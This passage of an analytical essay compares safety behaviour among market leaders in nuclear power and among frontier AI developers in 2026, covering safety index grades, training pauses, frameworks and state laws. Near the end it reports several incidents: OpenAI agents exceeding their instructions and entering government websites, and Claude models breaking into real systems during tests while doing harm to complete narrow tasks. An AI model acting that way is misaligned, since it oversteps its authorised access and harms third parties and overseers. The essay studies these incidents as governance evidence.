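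The difference mattered in March 1979, when a Babcock & Wilcox reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Hydrogen burned inside the large dry containment and briefly raised the pressure by about 28 psi, but the building held. Westinghouse's ice containments were typically designed for less than half that pressure, though a building can usually withstand much more than its design pressure. The NRC then required plants with ice containments to install igniters that would burn off hydrogen before it built up.

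The leaders' market share also weakened the regulator. By 1972 so many plants used or planned to use pressure suppression that Hendrie thought a ban might destroy the industry. The AEC could have rejected GE's design much more easily if GE had been a small vendor with one unusual plant. A leader that sells a risky product widely enough can therefore help set the minimum safety standard it has to meet.

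Montgomery and Quirk found that the average time to obtain a construction permit from the AEC rose from 12 months for applications in 1966 to 38 months for those in 1970. They attributed this partly to the AEC having too few staff for all the applications, so the delay is not in itself a sign of greater caution.

### When competitive firms bought the plants

Until the late 1990s, most American electricity companies were regional monopolies, and regulators set their prices to cover their costs. Many states then opened electricity generation to competition, and utilities sold almost half of the country's 103 reactors to companies that had to sell their power at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

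*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) uses a difference-in-differences method, which compares the change at plants that were sold with the change at the others over the same period. If, for example, incidents fell from ten to six a year at the sold plants and from ten to eight at the others, the method would attribute two of the four fewer incidents to the sale and the other two to improvements across the industry.

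Safety seemed to improve after the sales. Hausman found fewer unplanned power changes, fires and serious enforcement actions, and lower radiation exposure among workers. The estimates are imprecise because such events are rare, but the pattern appeared in several versions of the analysis.

The plants also produced more electricity. Davis and Wolfram (2012), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, found that deregulation and consolidation were associated with a 10% improvement in operating performance, worth about $2.5 billion a year. Most of the improvement came from shorter shutdowns. *Electricity market deregulation and environmental regulation* (2019) replicated the finding that sold plants produced more.

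These results suggest why safety did not suffer. Nuclear fuel is cheap, and staff and most other costs stay the same whether or not a reactor is running, so almost all the revenue from extra running time is profit. Picker (2011), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency in the U.S. Nuclear Power Industry*, puts the profit from an extra hour of operation at about $120,000 for a typical plant. A fault that closes the plant for a week therefore costs its owner about $20 million, plus repairs. Under the old system, customers would have paid much of that through higher prices. When the NRC considered the effects of consolidation, it similarly said that efficient plants tended to be the safest, but that excessive cost-cutting could still do harm in the long run.

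Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, questioned the safety improvement. They examined emergency shutdowns, one of the main measures in this research, and corrected what they considered mistakes in the data and methods. The effect of the sales became much smaller and less statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. There is little sign that competition made the plants less safe, but the evidence that it made them safer is fragile.

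Even a solid improvement in these measures would not show that the risk of a catastrophe had fallen. Hausman assumes that minor events and disasters are correlated, but nobody can check this directly. She also thinks the result depends on a strict regulator that can close an unsafe plant, since limited liability leaves a company with too little reason to prevent a catastrophe. An owner that expects to close a plant soon may skip repairs, much as an airline near bankruptcy may put off maintenance.

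The new owners competed but were not in a race, because a reactor usually sells all the electricity it can produce and its owner gains little by getting ahead of another nuclear operator. Company size also seems to have mattered little. By 2012 the three largest companies controlled a third of nuclear capacity, but the number of reactors a company ran explained very little of the gain in performance. These studies therefore support the claim that a profitable firm protects a valuable asset, but offer little evidence that a market leader takes more care.

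### Violations depend on the inspector

*The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (Feinstein, 1989) used data from more than 1,000 NRC inspections to study which plants broke safety rules most often. Violations might measure a company's care more directly than accidents do, but inspectors record only the violations they find.

Suppose a careless plant commits ten violations between inspections and its inspector finds 40% of them, while a more careful plant commits six and its inspector finds 90%. On average, the inspectors will record four violations at the careless plant and 5.4 at the careful one. Feinstein's models estimate the true rate of violations and the chance of detecting them together. They also allow for a violation that lasts from one inspection to the next, which could otherwise look like two.

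The GAO, the federal auditor, has noted that Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff use professional judgment to decide whether a problem counts as a violation and how serious it is. A simple count of violations at leading and lagging operators could therefore reflect differences between inspectors more than differences between the companies.

### Hostages of each other

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island began with equipment faults, including a valve that stuck open. The operators misunderstood what was happening and cut the flow of emergency cooling water. Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made a similar mistake in 1977, but their reactor was running at low power and they recovered in time. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied both reactors, urged the company to give its customers clearer instructions, but it had not done so by the time of the Three Mile Island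 accident.

The accident released little radiation, but it damaged the whole industry. The NRC stopped issuing new operating licences for about a year and required expensive changes at every plant. Operators that had done nothing wrong suffered for one company's failings, and they had reason to fear that another serious accident would end nuclear power in the United States.

US nuclear plant operators responded to the Three Mile Island accident by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979. The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* describes INPO's four main activities: inspecting plants and the companies that run them, accrediting their training, sharing lessons from incidents, and helping plants with problems. Inspection teams include experienced staff from other operators, who are harder to fool than outsiders and take ideas back to their own plants.

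INPO rates each plant from 1, the best, to 5. It doesn't publish the ratings, but chief executives learn how their plants compare at a private annual meeting, where a poor rating embarrasses them in front of other industry leaders. A poor rating also raises what a company pays for insurance from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the operators own together. The insurer provides essentially all the property insurance for American nuclear utilities, according to Captive International's *Nuclear power mutual's ratings affirmed* (2024).

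Strong operators had a financial reason to help weak ones. Suppose a serious accident at one plant would cost the owner of each other reactor $100 million in shutdowns and new requirements. If help for a weak plant cuts its yearly chance of such an accident from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, each of the other owners saves an average of $50,000 a year. If that help costs $1 million a year, no single owner would pay for it alone. But with 100 reactors in the country, the other owners together save almost $5 million a year, so they all benefit if they share the cost.

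The numbers above are invented, but the law did make operators pay for each other's accidents. Dubin and Rothwell (1987), in *Preparing for the Improbable*, examined the Price-Anderson Act, under which nuclear plants had about $660 million of liability cover at the time. Most of that would have come from charging every reactor's owner up to $5 million after an accident at any one reactor.

Through peer pressure, INPO could make demands that a government agency might not, but the owner of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania took them seriously only after the regulator had closed the plant. INPO had criticised Peach Bottom for years without much effect. In March 1987 the NRC ordered it to close after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the board of the owner, Philadelphia Electric, that the plant was an embarrassment to the industry, and the company's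 two most senior executives soon left.

Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other*, considers the industry's self-regulation a surprising success, and Wolak and Taylor credit INPO with comprehensive monitoring and strong incentives to reduce risk. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) also concludes that industry bodies were key to improving safety in nuclear power. Automatic emergency shutdowns at the average American reactor fell from about seven a year in 1980 to about one by 1990. But over the same period the NRC tightened its rules and operators gained experience, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement was due to INPO.

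Peer inspection also missed at least one major hazard. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking acid had eaten a hole about six inches deep in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the high-pressure water. The damage had developed over several years without INPO or the NRC catching it.

When INPO began, most of its members were regional monopolies, so an operator could share its best methods without losing customers to the company it helped. Wolak and Taylor argue that changes in the electricity industry have since created new conflicts between public safety and companies' finances. Reactor vendors, however, competed for orders. An accident could hurt all of them, but if GE had helped Westinghouse build a better plant, it might have lost the next order.

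### Windscale and Kyshtym

Two of the worst early nuclear accidents happened within two weeks of each other in 1957, in countries that were trying to catch up with the United States. Britain had helped to develop the wartime atomic bomb, but a 1946 American law largely ended the cooperation. Britain then built two reactors at Windscale, in north-west England, to make plutonium for its own bomb. By 1957 it also wanted a hydrogen bomb before an international agreement could ban testing, and it was using the reactors to make tritium, although they were not designed to do so.

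Radiation made energy build up in the reactors' graphite, and staff occasionally heated the graphite to release this energy safely. During one of these operations, in October 1957, part of a reactor caught fire. The instruments were badly placed for measuring the hottest parts of the core, and staff took more than two days to discover the fire. They eventually put it out with water. The government banned the sale of milk from about 200 square miles of farmland. Later estimates put the total number of resulting cancers at up to about 240.

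The rush for bombs clearly contributed to the fire. The reactors were running harder than their designers had planned, and the organisation was short of experienced staff. But the fire began during a safety procedure, and scientists did not fully understand how graphite stored energy. Britain had also taken precautions that took time and money. It rejected American-style water cooling partly because a loss of water could have caused a disaster, and Britain had no site remote enough. The physicist John Cockcroft insisted on filters for the chimneys after hearing of contamination near an American reactor. Many colleagues thought the filters were a waste of money, but they caught much of the radioactive material from the fire.

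The Soviet accident, at the Mayak plutonium plant near Kyshtym in the Urals, was worse. On 29 September 1957, a tank of liquid nuclear waste exploded after its cooling system failed and nobody repaired it. The explosion contaminated thousands of square miles, and the authorities eventually moved more than 10,000 people. In its first years, when the Soviet Union had few or no nuclear bombs, the plant had dumped waste directly into the Techa river, which villagers drank from. This was a much clearer shortcut than storing waste in the tank, which the plant had built partly to reduce the dumping.

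The United States led both countries in weapons and the material for making them, but it also contaminated land and people. A curie is a unit of radioactivity. The iodine figures in this table can be compared with each other, but not with the figure for mixed waste.

| Date | Place | Country's position | What escaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1944–47 | Hanford, United States | Ahead, though unsure of it during the war | About 685,000 curies of iodine-131, from normal operations |
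| December 1949 | Hanford, United States | Ahead | About 8,000 curies of iodine-131, in a deliberate release |
| March 1954 | Bikini Atoll, Marshall Islands (American test) | Ahead | Fallout from a bomb about 2.5 times as powerful as expected |
| 11 September 1957 | Rocky Flats, United States | Ahead | Plutonium, after a fire destroyed the filters |
| 29 September 1957 | Mayak, Soviet Union | Behind | About 20 million curies of mixed waste, a tenth of which drifted off the site |
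| 10 October 1957 | Windscale, Britain | Far behind | Roughly 20,000 to 50,000 curies of iodine-131 |

Hanford released more than ten times as much radioactive iodine in its first few years as the Windscale fire did. Workers at Hanford dissolved used fuel to extract plutonium, and most of the iodine would have decayed if they had first left the fuel to cool for a few months, but during the war they could not spare the time. American leaders had feared that Germany might build a bomb first, although its programme was far behind.

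After the war, Hanford let its fuel cool for longer before processing it, and iodine releases fell steeply. This fits the idea that a lead allows more caution, since the United States was then the only country with the bomb. But the end of the fighting may explain it just as well. The plant also released iodine in 1949, after the United States had been ahead for years, by processing fuel that had cooled for only 16 days. The purpose was apparently to test equipment for detecting Soviet plutonium production, and the public did not learn of the release until 1986.

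The laggards had the two worst accidents of 1957, but the leader's safety record was also flawed. Three programmes are too few to separate the effect of a country's rank from that of its political system, geography or luck. Population also affects the comparison, since the same release harms fewer people at a remote desert site than in a crowded area.

Companies also face pressures that these programmes largely escaped. A weapons programme has no customers who can leave, and in the 1950s the same government usually paid for the work, judged its safety and decided what the public could know. The Soviet Union did not admit to the Mayak explosion until 1989. Britain's prime minister, Harold Macmillan, suppressed the full report on Windscale, partly because he feared it would put the Americans off renewing nuclear cooperation. A private company may want to hide an accident for similar reasons,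 but it usually has less power to do so. States also tend to regard a rival's victory as far worse than a company would, and in many of the race models this leads to more risk-taking.

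## Frontier AI developers

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They race each other openly, and several of them have held the lead, so we can ask whether a company became more careful as it moved ahead.

### Capability and safety grades

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and competitors took about a year to match it. In December 2024 OpenAI still led with its o1 model, but Google and Anthropic were only a few months behind. Google took a narrow lead in late 2025 with Gemini 3. By November 2026 Anthropic led. That month, in *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, the testing company Artificial Analysis gave Anthropic's best public model 65 points on its index of general capability. It ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second and gave Meta's Muse Wonder 44. These rankings cover only models the public can use, and companies often have stronger ones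 in-house.

The best-known comparison of safety practices is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology. In the institute's first index, published in December 2024, Anthropic got a C and the other five companies got D+ or lower, according to a magazine article quoted in *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. The last column shows which companies have published a safety framework, a document that sets out which dangerous abilities a developer will test for and what it will do if it finds them.

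| Developer | December 2024 | December 2025 | July 2026 | Score, July 2026 (maximum 4.3) | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | D+ | C+ | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | F | D | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D | D | D- | 0.88 | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | D- | D- | 0.87 | No |
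| xAI | D- | D | F | 0.65 | Yes |
| DeepSeek | Not graded | D | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | F | 0.33 | No |

In 2026 the three most capable developers also had the three highest grades. If grades were unrelated to capability, the chance of that among nine companies would be 1 in 84. But the order within the top three has not followed capability. Anthropic came first in December 2024, when OpenAI had the best models, and again in December 2025, when Google did. Grades have not followed profits either, since Google and Meta earn far more than Anthropic or OpenAI and got lower grades.

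Part of the gap between the top three and the rest may come from how safety is measured. Anthropic published the first safety framework in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon followed. An index based on frameworks, detailed test reports and published safety research will favour the companies that invented these practices.

### How the index works

Seven experts on AI and its governance graded the companies for the July 2026 edition, using evidence the institute had collected up to 3 June. The evidence covers 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities), governance, and information sharing. Each expert gives a company a letter grade in the areas they know, judging it against a fixed standard rather than its rivals, and decides how much weight to give each indicator.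 The institute averages the grades within each area and then averages the six areas.

Small differences in score can change a letter grade. OpenAI's score of 2.28 was just below the 2.3 needed for a C+, so its apparent fall since December 2025 may mean very little.

The grades for individual areas are more informative than the overall grades. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got C+ in risk assessment (testing for dangerous abilities), and Anthropic and OpenAI tied on existential safety with D+. Anthropic's largest advantage over OpenAI was in governance (B against C), and it was also ahead on current harms, information sharing and safety frameworks. So Anthropic, the capability leader, looks better run and more open than its closest competitor, but the experts did not clearly rate its testing or long-term plans higher.

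The index has a serious weakness as a measure of safety investment, which the Future of Life Institute acknowledges. It relies mostly on what companies disclose, so it is hard to tell a secretive company from a careless one. The institute could not assess what companies spend on protecting their models from theft, because they rarely reveal it. Only five of the nine companies answered its questionnaire. Answering it counts towards the grade, as does endorsing a 2025 statement against superintelligence that the institute organised. However, the top four companies stay in the same order if we drop information sharing and average the letter grades for the other five areas.

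The index also doesn't adjust for company size. A large company might publish ten safety papers while putting 1% of its computing power into safety, and a small one might publish two while putting in 10%. Few figures exist on the share of computing power that companies put into safety. In 2023 OpenAI promised that over the next four years it would give a fifth of the computing power it had secured to date to a team working on how to control superhuman AI. It disbanded the team less than a year later, and Fortune reported that the team had never received anything close to that share. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly disclose how they divide their computing power and that independent auditors check the figures. Its sample disclosure shows 64% going to capabilities research and 4% to other research, but these numbers are invented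 for illustration.

Testing before release is easier to observe. The experts thought OpenAI tested for the broadest range of risks, and one praised Anthropic's tests for scheming, in which a model pursues hidden goals. But the leaders share some large gaps. None of the nine companies ran controlled trials to measure how much its current flagship model helps people do something dangerous, and almost none had a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI disclosed that outsiders tested its model only after employees had been using it widely for some time, too late to catch problems in that first period. No other company explained how its external tests related to internal use.

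### Pauses at the front

The best evidence that a leader will give up some of its lead for safety is Anthropic's delay in late 2026. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text and other data. Amodei said that Anthropic wanted time to improve its alignment work and protect the model from theft, and that no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, six weeks would be half its lead.

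The delay may set Anthropic back much less than that. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives a model-based estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

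Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. The forecasters think this would matter more, if the company kept it up throughout the period when AI takes over AI research. Amodei has proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

| Measure | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all office work |
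|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months later | About 3.5 to 5 months later |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The delays are modest because researchers can carry on with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. All these figures depend on one model of how AI progress speeds up, so they don't confirm each other.

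The pause could still be useful even if it delayed dangerous capabilities only briefly, since six extra weeks of security work could matter a great deal if someone were about to steal the model. But the pause is weaker evidence about leaders than it first appears, because Anthropic may have given up only a few days of progress, and outsiders can't easily check how much it gave up. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that if the announcement were a cover for racing ahead, an employee would probably expose it.

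OpenAI, which was close behind, also slowed down. In September 2026 it paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by entering government websites without permission. A week later it held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI's head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar". The announcement came just after a series of embarrassing incidents and the day before AI executives met President Trump, so the pause may reflect public pressure more than a comfortable position in the race.

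Several trailing companies look worse. For the first time since the index began, xAI did not answer the Future of Life Institute's questionnaire, and the institute found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team. The experts also cited reports that its Grok model had generated sexual images of real people, including minors, on a large scale. xAI has published a safety framework, but it doesn't tie dangerous test results to release decisions. Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud neither answered the questionnaire nor published a framework. Not disclosing safety practices is weak evidence of neglect, though, especially in China, where companies are accountable mainly to the government. The experts found that Alibaba's models did better than expected on safety tests, and thought the company had properly handled an incident in which one of its agents acted without permission.

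### A careless leader and a careful laggard

OpenAI's earlier record counts against the idea that leaders are careful. In May 2024, when OpenAI was still narrowly ahead, Jan Leike resigned as joint head of its team working on superhuman AI and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to examine its latest models, compared with six months for GPT-4. One GPT-4 tester said some of the model's dangerous abilities had emerged only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it.

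Staff departures are hard to interpret, because a company that hires many people who worry about safety will also lose many. For example, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, *AISN #81*.

OpenAI spent six months testing GPT-4 when it was far ahead, and cut testing to days once Google had caught up. OpenAI was at or near the front both times, so its rank explains little of the change, but its lead had shrunk from about a year to almost nothing. We would expect shorter testing if a long lead allows a developer to be more cautious, but also if OpenAI had become more commercial, with many more customers waiting for each release.

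Moonshot, a Chinese developer, was behind in the race when it gave up an unusual amount of performance for safety. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026). The new model was still much more dangerous than the previous one, which had scored only 33%.

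Moonshot had a particular reason to do this because it publishes its models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone can download a model and strip out its safeguards, but adding knowledge the model never acquired is harder. A developer that keeps its weights private can leave the knowledge in and try to block bad uses, so it gives up less for safety. The index does not cover Moonshot, and even if it did, a single decision about training data might hardly affect the grade.

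### Was Anthropic careful before it led?

Anthropic was cautious long before it took the lead. Its founders left OpenAI in 2020 and 2021, partly over how to develop AI safely. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research rather than release it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and won an enormous market. Anthropic did not release Claude until March 2023. It published its first safety framework later that year, while it was clearly behind. It already had the best grade in the first index.

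So Anthropic's lead cannot have caused most of the difference in safety investment between it and its rivals. A more likely explanation is the people who founded the company and those who chose to join it. Anthropic's rise is also evidence against the theory that only reckless companies get ahead, although it is only one company.

The evidence on how Anthropic changed as it took the lead is mixed. It got a C+ both in December 2025, when it was slightly behind Google, and in July 2026. It dropped its promise to pause alone in February 2026, but delayed training in November, when it was ahead. Amodei says that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. The clearest public example is its refusal to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions, which lost it a contract.

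A lead may still have made the latest pause easier. Another reader of StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic and OpenAI worried less about Chinese companies catching up because they had made it harder for those companies to train on their models' answers. This is speculation, but Anthropic already wanted to slow down, and a longer lead would have made doing so less risky. If the effect works this way, a lead would do little to slow a company that didn't already want to.

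In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) credits Anthropic with taking bold stands, some of which required substantial sacrifices, but judges its safety culture inadequate. A company can be the most careful in its industry and still fall short of what the risk requires.

### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Several frameworks make a developer's promises depend on what its competitors do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. The index's experts criticised this clause. They also found that Google DeepMind had in effect abandoned the commitments to pause in earlier versions of its framework, and that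 Meta had weakened its own.

There is a reasonable argument for such clauses. Suppose a rival releases a model without safeguards, and this raises the yearly chance of a serious attack from 1% to 5%. An attacker who can use that model gains little from a second one, so a second unprotected model might raise the chance only to 5.5%. Strict safeguards on the second model would then cost the same but prevent only half a percentage point of risk, instead of the four points they would have prevented if the rival had been careful.

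If every developer has a clause that lets it relax its safeguards when a rival lacks comparable ones, the least careful company sets the standard for everyone, and one careless release could loosen safeguards across the industry. The company that wants to relax its safeguards also decides whether the rival's are comparable, and it will be more inclined to decide that they are not when it is losing customers.

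These clauses should give laggards more room to relax than leaders. A follower can often point to a rival that has already released something as dangerous, but the company with the most capable model can't. The leader may therefore look more principled than its competitors even when they have all made the same promise. But the leader can use the same excuse once a rival catches up, and Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Kimi K3.1 Pro was only about three months behind the best public models.

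The companies' calls for an industry-wide slowdown are also conditional. By July 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause, but no company had offered to go first. According to the Future of Life Institute, each call depended on well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopping together on terms everyone could verify.

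### How AI differs from the older industries

Evidence from other industries is only useful where similar conditions hold in AI. This table simplifies, but it shows where AI is unusual.

| Industry | Who bears the harm | Can buyers judge safety? | Length of a typical lead | Minimum standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airlines | Mostly passengers and crew | Hardly | Little technological difference | Strict |
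| Aircraft makers | Mostly passengers and crew | Partly | Months to years | Approval before use |
| Car makers | Occupants and other road users | Partly | A few years for some devices | Strict for some devices |
| Driverless cars | Passengers and other road users | Partly | Years | Varies by state |
| Drugs | Mostly patients | Hardly | Months to years | Approval before sale |
| Nuclear power | Workers and neighbours | Hardly | Little between the top vendors | Licence before operation |
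| Frontier AI | Users and strangers | For some risks | Months | Mostly disclosure and audits |

AI can harm both its users and other people. Families have sued OpenAI and Google, alleging that chatbots encouraged relatives to kill themselves. The victims in those cases were users, so concern for their reputations should give the companies some reason to take care, as it does airlines. Cyberattacks are different because the victims may never have used the AI involved. Anthropic's Mythos model, for example, could find and exploit unknown flaws in nearly every major operating system and browser, sometimes for $50 or less per attempt.

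*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* puts numbers on the separate effects of rivalry and of this external harm. In its main example, three evenly matched companies race through the most dangerous stage of AI development in 18 months, whereas a common rule would stretch it to 69. Removing the contest for the prize would close about 65% of the resulting gap in the risk of catastrophe. If the risk at full speed were 25% rather than 75%, it would close about 44%. (Both figures are averages, because the answer depends on whether the contest or the external harm is removed first.)

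This result is encouraging for those who favour a strong leader, because it suggests that a company with no rivals to fear would slow down a lot out of self-interest. But the model includes only the companies' own potential losses, and no company in 2026 was far enough ahead to ignore its rivals.

### What buyers can see

Buyers can compare AI models on some kinds of safety more easily than passengers can compare airlines. Fatal crashes are too rare to separate one good airline from another, but a tester can send a model thousands of dangerous requests in an afternoon. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that tests each model with harmful requests and harmless ones on similar subjects. The score combines the share of harmful requests the model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, and gives more weight to the refusals. A model that refused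 everything would lose points. One of the five tests checks whether common tricks can overcome a model's refusals.

Nvidia and Microsoft helped develop the list of risks behind the index, which suggests large businesses want this information. If businesses choose models partly by such scores, a laggard could win customers by being safer, as Chrysler tried to do with airbags. A developer that publishes its weights would find this harder, because Artificial Analysis tests those models without the extra filters a company can put around a private model.

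The index initially covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, such as help with making weapons, and leaves out deception and model theft. It also doesn't tell buyers how a developer supervises the unreleased models that do its own research, where some of the worst accidents could begin. Buyers can't rely on marketing to fill these gaps, since the Future of Life Institute's experts found that public statements by the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were an unreliable guide to how the companies behaved.

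### A lead of months

Leads in AI are short. American companies are a few months apart, and Amodei says the American lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. By contrast, de Havilland flew a jet airliner about five years before Boeing, and Google began work on driverless cars several years before Uber. The race between Boeing and Airbus to sell re-engined jets, which produced the 737 MAX, is a closer match because the laggard was only about nine months behind.

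A lead of a few months gives the leader enough time for a round of testing or better security. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than any lead the United States has over China. Amodei is more optimistic and thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. On either view, today's leads are too short for all the safety work needed.

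Short leads also make it less practical to back a careful leader. Someone who joined the front-runner in 2024 because it was ahead would have been working for a follower two years later.

### Accidents as warnings

AI companies had serious but limited accidents in 2026, which gave them a chance to learn before anything worse happened. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models got into real computer systems without permission. Anthropic was testing the models' hacking skills without their usual safeguards, and a mistake in an outside company's test environment let them reach the internet. The UK's AI Security Institute separately reported that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's tests.

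Anthropic blamed the incidents on poor security and two faults in the models. The models reasoned their way to convenient conclusions, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic had described both faults in earlier reports on its models. The incidents resemble the DC-10's cargo door failures more than the Comet crashes in that the developer already knew about the weakness. But Anthropic reported the incidents publicly, changed some of its practices within about a month, and planned an independent review.

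Lessons from AI failures may not stay useful for as long as lessons from aircraft accidents. Metal fatigue works the same way in every aircraft, so Boeing could apply the findings of the Comet investigation for decades. AI developers replace their models every few months, and a more capable model may fail in ways that its predecessor could not, perhaps too badly for anyone to learn from the failure.

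### The legal minimum

The rules for frontier AI in 2026 mostly required companies to describe their precautions and report accidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, shortens the deadline to 72 hours for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) puts the maximum fine for a first violation at $1 million, which is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company covered and a far smaller share for the leaders. Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

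Voluntary promises have not led every developer to write a safety framework. Four of the nine companies in the index had none, and any that these laws cover will have to write one to avoid the penalties. But a developer can comply with a disclosure rule by publishing a weak framework. The FAA and the FDA, by contrast, can keep an aircraft or a drug off the market until they judge it safe enough.

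Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, agreeing to four layers of safety controls and audits. The White House later gave them until 31 December to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). The Accord has no penalties and does not limit how fast a company may develop AI. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* suggests that the missing speed limit matters. In its main example, making every company put a quarter of its computing power into safety lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 54%, while slowing all of them to a common pace lowers it to about 4%. The exact numbers depend heavily on the paper's assumptions.

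The US government has sometimes gone further than these rules. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 within days of its release, citing national security. The department used export-control powers, which were not designed to set safety standards, so other developers could learn little from the decision about what they would have to do.

The leaders are also trying to shape the rules. Amodei wants a federal law that sets minimum standards and lets states go further in most areas, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). But a draft bill that leaked from Anthropic a few weeks earlier would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz doubted it was better than no bill. A company that already meets a standard gains when its rivals have to meet it too, so a leader may sincerely want strict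 rules and still prefer those that suit it. General Electric's reactors became so common that regulators hesitated to ban their design, and a dominant AI developer could gain similar influence.

Whether a strict minimum is possible depends partly on the technology. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, concludes that controls like those on nuclear technology could suit AI if it poses serious risks, requires large resources to build and use, and relies on physical equipment that inspectors can monitor. Training a frontier model meets these conditions fairly well, because it requires huge data centres of specialised chips. If dangerous AI is cheap and widely available, Vermeer thinks the better precedent is genetic engineering, where scientists agreed on shared norms. The same AI model may resemble nuclear technology during training and genetic engineering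 after its developer publishes the weights. Inspectors could monitor training in a handful of buildings, but anyone with enough computing power can run a copy of a published model, and regulators cannot recall it.
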